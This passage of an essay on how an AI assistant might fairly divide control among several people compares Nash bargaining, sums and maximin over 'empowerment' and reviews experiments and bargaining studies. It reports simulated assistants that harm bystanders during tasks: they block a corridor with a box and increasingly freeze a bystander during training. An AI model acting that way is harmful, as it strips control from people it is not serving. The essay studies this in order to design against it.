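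These percentages come from layouts in which the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose, so they do not estimate how often the problem would arise in real homes. The program that generates the layouts looks for a starting square where boxes can trap the user, puts boxes around it, and places the rest away from the bystander's shortest path to the goal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a corridor that only one person can pass through at a time.

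In one hand-designed layout, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the bystander's way out of a corridor. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It never pulls the box back, because its objective ignores the bystander. The sum, the product and maximin would all favour stepping aside here. Much of the harm in such a layout could therefore come from ignoring the bystander rather than from a real conflict over control.

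Limiting the assistant's abilities did not reliably protect the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet disempowered the bystander about as much. When Yang and colleagues let an assistant freeze the bystander, it used this ability more and more as training went on.

The revised paper also proves that the bystander must end up disempowered if two conditions hold. The first is that the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference assistant does. The second is that the resulting losses exceed everything the bystander gains from other differences in the assistant's behaviour. This follows almost directly from adding up the bystander's gains and losses, but it gives designers a reason to look for actions that close off a bottleneck.

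### What happened when the assistant counted both people

Yang and colleagues then tested whether including the bystander in the objective would help. They took one map in which the assistant could push and pull boxes and made 110 versions of it by moving the keys and goals. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, so the assistant could not push the box there.

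Training the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts, but lowered the user's reward. Yang and colleagues had expected the sum to be less effective at protecting the bystander. In one layout they describe in detail, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. If we used the random assistant as the disagreement point, both would have gained from that policy.

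The experiment used the sum of bits, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of option counts, so it doesn't show what an assistant would do if it maximised the product of bits. The two rules differ most when one person can gain a great deal while the other has almost nothing, and the experiment probably contained few such cases. In the revised version's algorithm, the score measures only how much a person's first action reveals about where they end up, assuming that everyone moves at random afterwards. With five possible actions, nobody can score more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so a policy like our policy 1, which gives Ana 7 bits and Ben none, could not arise. The sum may therefore have protected the bystander better here than it would with a longer horizon and a larger space.

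One practical advantage of estimating empowerment this way is that each state has a fixed score, because the estimate assumes that the assistant also moves at random. A designer could therefore replace the sum with a product at each step. Yang and colleagues have released their code, and training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. Repeating the training on the 106 layouts with a product of bits would take less than six hours.

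The main difficulty would be layouts where somebody starts with no control. The product stays at zero until both people have some, so removing the first of two boxes gives the assistant no sign of progress. Adding a small constant to each score would help, but the results could then depend on the constant. A useful test would compare several constants and include layouts where helping one person necessarily reduces the other's control, since the rules tend to agree when the assistant can step aside.

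Even then, each grid has only 25 squares and two people, who are computer programs that follow fixed rules to find a short path to their goals. They do not complain, make agreements or change their habits when the assistant gets in their way. Yang and colleagues also point out that an assistant that counts everyone's empowerment has to know what each bystander is able to do, which may be unrealistic when there are many. In the flat, the robot might learn this about Ana and Ben over several months, but it would have to guess for a visitor with a suitcase and a bad knee.

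## Do people accept the compromises a Nash product picks?

Unlike the simulated people in Disempower-Grid, Ana and Ben can object to what an assistant does. Whether a compromise is fair and whether to agree to it are separate judgements that may differ. An outsider might consider policy 2 fair to both of them, while Ana refuses it because policy 1 would give her more. Ben might agree to a policy he thinks unfair because he would have even less without an agreement. Questionnaires about other people's outcomes measure judgements of fairness. Bargaining experiments, in which people keep what they agree on, come closer to measuring what people would agree to. The main studies of both kinds concern health services, fruit and small sums of money, and none asked people to divide empowerment.

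### Judging a compromise from outside

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to advise an imaginary health department. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals, which would, for example, shorten waiting times or make medical visits cheaper. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal saves two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The second proposal has a smaller sum (153 against 203) but a larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

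Four groups of 102 people took part. One group saw only the numbers. Another also saw an area chart, on which the option with the highest sum covers the most space. A third saw the numbers and a three-dimensional chart, on which the option with the highest product is the box with the largest volume. The fourth saw the numbers and both charts. The table shows how often people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, picked the option each rule favours. Random guessing would match each rule 33 per cent of the time.

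| Visual aid | People: product's choice | People: sum's choice | People: shared choice when the rules agree | GPT-4: product's choice | GPT-4: shared choice when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |

The percentages for people come from 216 answers per row where the rules disagreed and 132 per row where they agreed. People preferred the product to the sum by a large margin, and the charts do not seem to have caused this, since the preference was strongest with the chart that favours the sum. But without a chart, people often did not choose a proposal that both rules ranked first, so many were probably guessing or following some other rule.

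That other rule could be a preference for equality. Every saving in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With those values, the sum and the product have different outright winners only when one proposal gives 101, 101 and 1 and another gives 51 to everyone. The product favors the second, as would someone who simply likes equal shares. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product's choice over maximin's. That comparison depends on ties and on a second set of scenarios with random values from 1 to 101, because the product and maximin never have different outright winners when the only values are 1, 51 and 101.

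The researchers also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product's option wherever the two rules differed, but with a moderate penalty both rules picked the same option in every scenario. The answers therefore support the product over a plain sum much more clearly than over other rules that count inequality against an option. The wording may also have helped the product, because asking for a "compromise" could steer people towards a middle option.

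When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 never picked the option with the highest sum, but when they agreed, it often failed to pick the option they agreed on. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed a similar pattern. The versions tested, from June 2023 for GPT-4 and February 2024 for Claude, are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current assistants. Still, they show why agreeing with people in cases where the rules disagree is weak evidence that a model reasons about compromise as people do.

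Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice between the sum and the product matters. They converted three existing datasets of moral judgements into problems of this kind, and the two rules disagreed in about 1.5 per cent of cases or fewer. The rules disagreed in 17 per cent of the researchers' own random scenarios. The rate depends heavily on how researchers turn judgements into numbers, so neither figure predicts how often the rules would disagree for a household robot.

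### The same numbers as needs or as tastes

An older questionnaire distinguishes the Nash product from equality more clearly. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both want the fruit only for the vitamin.

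Other applicants saw the same numbers presented as tastes (the price each man would pay for the fruit) or as beliefs about how much of the vitamin the fruit contains. In the first four rows of the table, Smith gets the remaining grapefruit and all the avocados.

| Jones gets | Scores (Jones, Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
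| 8 grapefruit | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |
| 6 of each fruit | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |

If both men get nothing without an agreement, the Nash product is largest when Jones gets all the grapefruit. Only 2 per cent of respondents chose this division when the numbers described needs, against 35 per cent when they described tastes. Maximising the sum gives the same division, so the result counts against both rules for needs. If each man would get half of each fruit without an agreement, the Nash rule gives Jones nine grapefruit. Even if we count everyone who chose either division, the Nash rule has 10 per cent support for needs and 59 per cent for tastes.

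Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith's body worse at absorbing the vitamin, so that he got only 20 milligrams from each fruit. This multiplies all his scores by the same factor, so the Nash division stays the same. But 82 per cent of respondents now gave Jones only four grapefruit, which again left the two men with equal amounts of the vitamin. When Smith's willingness to pay fell by the same proportion, only 6 per cent made that adjustment, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. Respondents rejected scale invariance for needs, but were much more willing to ignore a change in scale for tastes.

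Support for equality fell when it required a larger sacrifice from Jones. If Smith got only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, giving Smith and Jones equal amounts of the vitamin would leave Jones with two grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose that. This resembles the earlier case in which maximin would have the robot spend 99 per cent of its day on Ben. Respondents seem to want needs met equally unless that takes too much from someone else, and neither maximin nor the Nash product captures this pattern.

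Yaari and Bar-Hillel also asked a question whose answers challenge every rule that looks only at scores. They changed what the two men needed without changing the possible pairs of scores. Jones now needed some of the vitamin in avocados to make use of the one in grapefruit, while Smith needed only avocados. Support for equal scores fell from 82 to 37 per cent, and support for scores of 1,200 and 600 rose from 2 to 38 per cent. The scores of 1,200 and 600 now came from giving each man six avocados, the only fruit they both needed, which may have looked like an equal split. People could likewise favour different divisions in two flats that allow the same combinations of bits, depending on which rooms the residents have to share.

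The applicants had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination, so some may have looked for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice. But audiences at lectures gave similar answers. In one version, respondents had to say how Jones and Smith would divide the fruit themselves if both wanted a just division. The answers were almost the same, but this version doesn't show what two people would accept if they also cared about their own shares.

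### What bargainers agree to

In Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), 30 pairs of male students bargained face to face and kept what they agreed on. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Another ten divided a dollar under a rule that capped one person's share at 60 cents. All ten also chose 50 cents each, as the Nash rule predicts, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given the capped person 37.5 cents.

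The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. Scale invariance implies 30 chips each, or 60 cents and 30 cents. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so that each received 40 cents. The experiment's results were therefore consistent with the Nash rule's fourth condition but not with scale invariance, which all ten pairs violated.

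The students could see what a chip was worth to the other person, which matters. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe an experiment they had published in 1979. Pairs bargained anonymously by computer over lottery tickets, and a person with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning their own prize. With the poker chips, a second 20 cents might matter less to someone than the first. Lottery tickets avoid this problem because the value of a chance at a fixed prize rises in proportion to the number of tickets.

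When one person's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75, the Nash rule still predicted an equal split of the tickets. Equal expected winnings would require giving 75% of the tickets to the person with the smaller prize, a gap of 50 percentage points. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got an average of 35 percentage points more than the other. Among the 8 pairs in which each person knew only their own prize, the average gap was close to zero.

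The second result may not support scale invariance, because people might have split equally whatever they could both see. Roth and Malouf tested this in a new experiment where 46 pairs divided chips. In some games, each chip the second person gave up gave the first two more. For these games, scale invariance predicts 75 chips for the first person and 37.5 for the second. That prediction failed even when people knew only the value of their own chips and so couldn't compare the money. They mostly agreed on 50 each, and the average gap was between about 2 and 7 chips.

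When both players knew that a chip was worth three times as much to one of them, most agreements fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. The players agreed in all but 7 of the 184 games, which suggests that they found these divisions acceptable as parties to the bargain. We can't tell from this whether they thought the divisions were fair or merely expected the other player to insist on them.

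People did not insist on equality when it helped nobody. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, one person could have up to 60 per cent of the tickets and the other up to 30, and both could get their maximum at once. In 17 of 19 trials they agreed on 60 and 30 instead of 30 each. This supports the earlier suspicion that few households would follow the plain egalitarian rule, which would deny Ana two bits that she could have without Ben losing anything.

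Practice may also shape what people accept. *Intuitions of Compromise* identifies *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) as the only earlier study to examine people's responses to both the Nash product and the sum. In that study, experimenters conditioned people to use one of four bargaining solutions and then studied whether the habit lasted. *Intuitions of Compromise* reports that it was harder to push people towards the sum's outcome. If habit can affect bargaining, residents who have lived with a robot for a year may defend its rule partly because they are used to it.

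### From money and fruit to control

To apply these results to empowerment, we have to decide what people would be shown. Someone told about policy 1 would hear that Ana has 128 options and Ben has one, or hear about particular rooms and switches, but probably not about 7 bits and 0 bits. People would choose policy 1 if they multiply the numbers they see, because 128 × 1 is more than 16 × 4, but they would reject it if they want to avoid leaving anyone with almost nothing. That motive could also explain their choices in the health scenarios. We can't determine from existing data which they would do, or whether a designer should multiply bits or option counts.

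The bargaining results raise the same problem for agreements. If a robot's app shows Ana and Ben how many rooms each can reach, they may settle on equal numbers of rooms, even if Ben can do much less in his. A different display could lead them to a different agreement about the same flat.

The difference between needs and tastes probably matters most. Ben's route to the bathroom is a need, and the colour of Ana's bedroom lights is a taste. The fruit experiment suggests that people would want the robot to compensate Ben for obstacles to his needs and would be less concerned about obstacles to his tastes. No rule applied to total bits can make that distinction, because each bit of empowerment counts the same whether it serves a need or a taste.

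### A test with the three policies

An experiment could describe the three policies to people by what Ana and Ben can each do. Under policy 1, Ana would decide seven yes-or-no matters, such as whether a door is open or a lamp is on, and Ben would decide none. Under policy 2, she would decide four and he would decide two. Under policy 3, each would choose one of five places to be. Half the participants would read this description, and half would see the option counts. People who multiply whatever numbers they see should choose policy 2 after reading the description and policy 1 after seeing the counts.

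Some participants would also learn who had more control before the robot arrived. The table shows the choices the rules predict if that earlier level of control is the disagreement point.

| What participants learn | Nash product of gains in bits | Sum of bits | Smaller score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier control | Policy 2 | Policy 1 | Policy 3 |
| Ben had four options and Ana had one | Policy 3 | Policy 1 | Policy 3 |
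| Ana had eight options and Ben had one | Policy 2 | Policy 1 | Policy 3 |

The first row assumes a disagreement point of zero bits for both. A shift in support from policy 2 to policy 3 between the first two rows would suggest that people measure gains relative to earlier control. The experiment would need about 170 people in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support for policy 2 from 50 to 35 per cent. Another version could keep the same numbers but describe Ben's options as access to the bathroom and the telephone, or as a choice of music.

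Outsiders would judge which policy is fairest. Other participants would take the roles of Ana and Ben, negotiate, and then spend an hour in a simulated flat under the policy they had agreed on. The experimenters should tell them what happens if they fail to agree, and vary this separately from the history. Suppose Ana had eight options last month, but neither person will have any control if the talks fail. Her bargaining position is then the same as in a version without that history, so if she still gets more, people are respecting a claim based on the past. The experimenters could also tell only one person about the history. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows.

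Each negotiator should also rate the fairness of all three policies, with half of the negotiators doing so before learning their role and the other half after the talks. The ratings would identify people who sign an agreement they consider unfair or refuse one they consider fair.

The experimenters would have to be careful about payment. If they paid people for reaching a target drawn at random from 128 outcomes, someone with 16 options would expect to earn four times as much as someone with 4. Participants would then be bargaining over money in proportion to their option counts, much as the students did with poker chips. Letting them use the flat for tasks they chose themselves would give less tidy data, but it would better reflect the purpose of control, which is to let people pursue their own goals.

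## Does bargaining suit conflicts over control among people served by one AI?

Bargaining theory fits Ana and Ben's decision about whether to buy a robot together well, since either can refuse. It fits less well once the robot is running, especially if the robot is more powerful than either of them and scores them by options they may not want.

### Why people might agree to share an assistant

Two people who cannot agree on how a shared AI should behave may each buy their own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that this could lead to disputes between a couple's domestic robots or an arms race between two states. A jointly owned system will exist only if every party finds it attractive. The Nash bargaining solution meets this condition because it excludes any outcome that leaves someone worse off than they would be without an agreement.

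*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a moral case for agreement. It describes a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than with their best outside option. On this view, agreement prevents one party from imposing its view on the others. Maximizing a sum of bits can give Ana everything if she gains enough, so it offers no such protection.

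A bargaining rule can also be made public, so that the residents can check whether the robot follows it. Current assistants often lack an explicit rule for such conflicts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on serving several people at once. Nearly all followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94 to 87 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86 to 62 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that without a rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour whoever words a request more assertively.

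The paper describes the general problem as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities within rules about authority and privacy. It tests whether models follow a stated policy, and leaves the choice of weights among people with different preferences to future work. In one test, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call this ranking a test setting, not a recommendation, and say users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. With a published formula, Ana and Ben would have a specific rule to contest.

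### When people disagree about the facts

Critch considers two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and none from no cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although one of them will get nothing.

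Critch proves that any Pareto optimal policy for people with different beliefs must work in a similar way. It judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it changes how much each person counts as evidence comes in:

weight now ∝ starting weight × probability this person gave to what the robot has observed.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights. Ana expects the lift in their building to work on 90 per cent of days, and Ben expects 60 per cent. If it works on nine of the next ten days, that record was about 9.6 times as likely under Ana's beliefs as under Ben's. Her weight rises to 91 per cent and his falls to 9, even if the robot's decisions have nothing to do with the lift.

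In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated a robot moving on ice on behalf of two people, called its principals. The first believed that the robot's moves always succeed, while the second believed that they fail a fifth of the time, and each wanted it to reach a different goal. When moves always succeeded, the robot headed for the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first's after eight successes in a row. On slippery ice, its first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

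So equal influence at the start may not last. A resident who was certain of something false could permanently lose all influence over the robot, and a newcomer who knew little about the building would tend to lose influence to someone who knew it well. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. Critch admits that this assumption is unrealistic when one person has seen things the other has not.

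A robot that computes everyone's empowerment from one model of the flat avoids this shift. If the cake robot uses its own probability p that the cake will look red, the bet's product of expected utilities is 900p(1 − p), which is at most 225, while halving the cake gives 400. If the robot instead uses each person's own beliefs, the bet's product is 27 × 27 = 729, so the robot chooses the bet. Using one model therefore helps to keep control equal, but the robot then refuses a bet that both people want.

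A designer could compromise by guaranteeing each resident a minimum of control and letting them bet only the control they have above that minimum. This might also keep the arrangement stable. Desai and colleagues warn that people who see the robot turning against them may be tempted to end the cooperation.

### Should the stronger person get more?

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide evenings between a pianist and a trumpeter who could hear each other through a wall. The trumpeter got more evenings because he minded both playing at once less than the pianist did. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), replied that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later claim that a fair agreement must eliminate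 the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society.

Brian Barry made a related distinction in *Theories of Justice* (1989). Under justice as mutual advantage, the terms of an agreement reflect how well each side could do without it. Under justice as impartiality, which Barry defended, the terms must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

The objection applies to the flat even if nobody makes a threat. Ana got 7 of the 10 bits because she usually reached the robot first, and Ben could reasonably have asked why being slower should leave him with less than half as much control as Ana.

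Setting everyone's fallback to zero would remove Ana's advantage, but it would leave her with 5 bits instead of the 6 she would have without an agreement. Bargaining guarantees that everyone gains from joining only if we measure gains from what each person would have without an agreement. Those positions already reflect unequal power, so any disagreement point that guarantees Ana a gain must also take her advantage into account.

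Whether a rule should consider people's alternatives to sharing a robot depends on whether they can leave. If Ana can buy her own robot, a rule that ignores this option may result in no shared robot, which may leave Ben worse off. If a landlord installs the robot and nobody can opt out, Ana's refusal changes nothing, so there is no practical reason to reward her for being able to do well alone.

### A bargain that nobody makes

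An assistant that can impose any division it likes has no agreement to enforce. It calculates what two idealised people would agree to from a starting point that its designer chose. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in Rawls's theory, arguing that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. If the terms are fair, it must be for some reason other than Ana's and Ben's consent.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* accepts that an AI will often have to approximate the ideal agreement because its resources are limited. When asking everyone would take too long, it is sensible for the AI to predict what they would agree to. But that prediction requires a model of what people want, so a robot that knows only how many bits of empowerment each person has cannot make it.

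If a landlord has installed the robot and nobody can refuse it, supporters of the Nash product also cannot appeal to people's willingness to join.

People who cannot leave also lose a way to protect themselves. If the losing principal in Desai and colleagues' simulation could stop cooperating, they could at least threaten to do so. If Ben can't switch the robot off or move out, he has to trust that it will keep applying the published rule. Being able to leave is therefore valuable even if nobody in the household ever does.

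### What the scores leave out

In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer criticised the use of bargaining theory for questions of justice. He objected that the theory reduces a situation to a set of possible scores and discards other facts that matter, such as people's rights and needs and who produced the things they are dividing.

Suppose a robot serves Ana and Ben, and the same pairs of empowerment scores are possible for them in two different flats. In one flat, the robot can make room for Ana by moving her boxes into a shared storeroom. In the other, it can do so only by moving them into Ben's bedroom. If the disagreement points are also the same, the Nash rule must choose the same pair of scores in both flats, although most people would say that Ben has a claim to his bedroom that he does not have to the storeroom.

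Roemer took the argument further in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (online 2016), where a problem includes the actual alternatives, people's utilities for them, and the alternative that results if they disagree. He restates Nash's conditions for rules that can use all this information, and shows that these conditions hardly restrict the choice.

Nash's proof expands the feasible set into a large square. The added points are only pairs of numbers, and the proof doesn't specify what policies would produce them. Adding them is legitimate if any two situations with the same scores must have the same solution, an assumption known as welfarism. If a rule can distinguish Ben's bedroom from the storeroom, we can no longer infer the real situation's solution from the invented one's. The uniqueness of the Nash product therefore depends on welfarism as well as on the conditions that Nash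 listed.

In a reply in the same journal issue, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) generally agreed with Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory as an approach to distributive justice. He mainly disagreed about a separate theorem on equality of resources, arguing that its axioms require a less extreme form of welfarism than Roemer suggested.

A defender of the Nash product can answer much of the objection by adding the missing facts about who has a right to what before the bargaining starts. The robot could treat Ben's bedroom as his and exclude every policy that fills it with Ana's boxes. The rule would then divide only the control that nobody has a prior claim to. This design is workable, but if nearly every disputed space in the flat already belongs to somebody, those rights determine most of the outcome and leave little for the rule to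 divide.

Empowerment captures some facts that utility can obscure, such as whether Ben can get through a doorway, but unlike utility, it leaves out what people want.

### Options both people would give up

Suppose the robot has a month to refit the flat. It can either install folding furniture, which would let each resident arrange their space in eight ways, or build a loom for Ana and a darkroom for Ben. The loom and darkroom would take up room permanently, leaving each resident only four arrangements. Ana loves weaving and Ben loves photography, so both would much rather have the second plan.

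| Plan | Bits (Ana, Ben) | Product of bits | Utility (Ana, Ben) | Product of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding furniture | 3, 3 | 9 | 6, 6 | 36 |
| Loom and darkroom | 2, 2 | 4 | 10, 10 | 100 |

When both fallbacks are zero, the Nash product of empowerment selects the furniture, although both residents would trade it away. The sum and maximin select it too, because it gives each person more bits of empowerment. Changing the bargaining rule therefore cannot fix the problem, which comes from scoring options by empowerment.

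Nash's own example has the same feature. Bill owned five of the nine objects and Jack owned four, and their exchange reversed those numbers. If we had scored each man by the number of objects he owned, the product of their scores would have been 20 before and after, and the exchange would have looked pointless. It helped them both because each gave up things that the other valued more.

Relying entirely on what people want today can be a mistake. Ana might lose interest in weaving after a month, and the loom would still be there. Ben might say he doesn't mind losing access to the balcony because he stopped hoping to reach it years ago. Keeping options open protects people in both cases. But a robot that maximises the product always favours this protection, even when two well-informed adults have decided they no longer need it.

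One solution is to use empowerment only to set the starting positions. The robot would propose the folding furniture and let the residents replace it with any plan they both prefer. The furniture then becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain, this time over utility. The loom and darkroom give each resident a gain of 4, for a product of 16, so both accept. Under this arrangement, neither resident could lose options without agreeing to it, although one could still pressure the other.

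To find such trades by itself, the robot would need to learn what people want, and they may mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose among options and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person might choose an option they like less to influence what the robot does later, but they would then miss out on the better one. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

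The flat may meet that condition if Ana and Ben do much of the arranging themselves. Pretending to want a loom would then take Ana several weekends. But both papers assume that the robot maximises a sum of payoffs, so a robot that maximised a product might create different incentives.

Withholding information can also do damage even when nobody lies. In tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, assistants had to find meeting times that suited everyone. The best model succeeded in 85 per cent of cases when people disclosed their full availability and 75 per cent when they disclosed only part of it.

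### Control over other people

Some of a person's options restrict somebody else. Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach four places, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. The robot could fit a lock to Ben's door and give Ana the remote control. If we count the state of the lock as part of the outcome, Ana now has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits.

Ben's score depends on how we expect Ana to use the lock. If she never uses it, he still has 2 bits. If she locks him in half the time, and he knows whether the door is locked before he acts, he has 1 bit on average. The table also includes an arrangement where each resident can lock the other in. A resident who is locked in can still operate the other's lock, which gives them 1 bit.

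| Arrangement | Ana, Ben (bits) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Ana has a lock and never uses it | 3, 2 | 6 |
| Ana has a lock and uses it half the time | 3, 1 | 3 |
| Each has a lock and neither uses it | 3, 3 | 9 |
| Each has a lock and uses it half the time | 2, 2 | 4 |

The product of the residents' empowerment, measured in bits, is highest when each could lock the other in but never does. It is also no lower when they lock each other in half the time than when there are no locks. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, Ana dominates Ben if she can lock him in whenever she likes, even if she never does. The product can therefore be higher with domination than without it.

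A designer could prohibit such arrangements before any bargaining takes place, so that Ana could not get a lock on Ben's door however large the gain in bits. As with Gauthier's proviso, it is hard to decide what the prohibition should cover, because some acceptable acts also restrict other people. Ben removes a place Ana could have gone when he shuts the bathroom door behind him, and Ana would be right to lock the medicine cabinet if a toddler came to stay.

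We could instead leave these options available but count them differently. One way is to score people only on where they themselves can go. Ana's lock would then add nothing to her score, and using it half the time would lower the product from 4 to 2. But a lock that she never used would leave the product at 4, so the robot would have no reason to refuse her one. We could also score Ben as if Ana always locked him in, which would make the product zero. But if we did this for everything people could do to each other, nearly everyone's score would be close to zero, as with the guaranteed minimum.

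Yang and colleagues' tests in Disempower-Grid, where some assistants could freeze the bystander, give some evidence on these two approaches. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 58 per cent of layouts when it could not freeze the bystander and 96 per cent when it could. For an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment, the figures were 31 and 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the second assistant's calculation allowed for them by assuming that the bystander moved at random.

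The results suggest that a prohibition can matter a great deal under one objective and very little under another, although the layouts differed between conditions. It would therefore make sense to prohibit the most serious forms of control, such as confinement, rather than rely on the scores to discourage them. The scores could discourage minor restrictions, which would be impractical to list in full.

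### People who are not at the table

A Nash product includes only the people whose scores the designer multiplies. If a neighbour uses the same hallway but her score is left out, the robot can block her way without lowering the product. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a negotiation among people with different values, and counts people a system affects indirectly as stakeholders. But the neighbour did not buy the robot, and it is not obvious that she should have as much influence over it as Ana and Ben.

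The robot could instead treat the bystander's control as a constraint and exclude policies that lower it. Whether a policy counts as lowering it depends on what the policy is compared with. In the layout where the bystander starts boxed into a corner, Yang and colleagues' assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. This disempowers the bystander compared with an assistant that moves boxes at random, but not compared with one that does nothing.

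Counting someone as a full party changes everyone else's share. Suppose the robot can divide 10 bits however it likes and all fallbacks are zero. Ana and Ben get 5 each. If Ana's partner Dan moves in and becomes a third party, each person gets 3.33 bits, so Ana and Dan together get two thirds. If they bargain as a couple with a single score, they get half. John Harsanyi called this disadvantage of acting together the joint-bargaining paradox.

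The change may be fair because Dan is a real person, but it would be unfair if Ana got the same result by registering a second account under a false name. The designer could give Ana and Dan exponents of one half each, which would return Ben's share to 5 bits. But the Nash conditions leave open whether to count people, couples or accounts, and that decision can matter more than the choice between Nash and another rule.

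Children raise a different problem, because more options are not always good for them. An open window or a cupboard full of bleach increases a toddler's empowerment over the next minute. Measuring empowerment over a longer period helps, since an accident could remove most of the child's later options, but it also makes the calculation harder. A parent could bargain on the child's behalf, but the parent would also be competing with the child for the robot's help.

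Future people cannot agree to anything, and the robot's policy may affect how many of them there are. Changing everyone's unit of empowerment leaves the Nash product's ranking unchanged if the number of people is fixed, but can change it if the number varies. Suppose the flat could hold two people with 3 bits each or six people with 1.5 bits each. The products are 9 and 11.4, so the flat with six people ranks higher. In nats, the products are 4.3 and 1.3, so the flat with two people ranks higher.

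People who want to include future generations may still fail to do so through a bargain. Suppose a tenth of the parties insist on keeping their share of power for ever, and the rest will pass theirs on to the next generation. If a tenth of each new generation also insists, permanent holders have 10 per cent of the power after one round, 19 per cent after two and more than half after seven. A rule that needs everyone's consent can therefore lock power in place even though most people in every generation would prefer to share it.

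### One bargain for everybody, or many small ones?

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes a similar approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He argues for aligning such systems to a process that responds to every person's entire set of values, and he presents bargaining theory as one attempt to capture this ideal. Part of his argument is that if everyone tries to build AI that serves only their own values, they may race each other and destroy much of what they hoped to gain.

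John also argues that deep democracy would protect minorities better than majority voting and would take into account how much people care. Suppose 99 residents of a block want a garden on the roof and one wants a pigeon loft, and each resident's benefit is proportional to the area used for what they want. A majority vote would give the pigeon keeper nothing, while the Nash product, with everyone's fallback set at zero, would give him 1 per cent of the roof. If the residents bargain over everything at once, he might exchange his share of the roof for a week's use of the workshop, which he values more.

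A Nash product of empowerment would not be a deep democracy in John's sense, because it does not depend on people's values. It would leave the pigeon keeper with options whether or not any of them involved pigeons. It could still be useful when nobody has reliable information about what people want, or when people expect their values to change.

Critics of deep democracy doubt that it is a definite proposal. Almost everyone would like a process that responds fully to every person's values, but any actual process has to make trade-offs that are easy to overlook in the ideal. They also question whether there will be a single system to align. AI companies currently sell models that follow separate instructions from many people, and customers might not want a model that put a plan for all humanity ahead of their requests.

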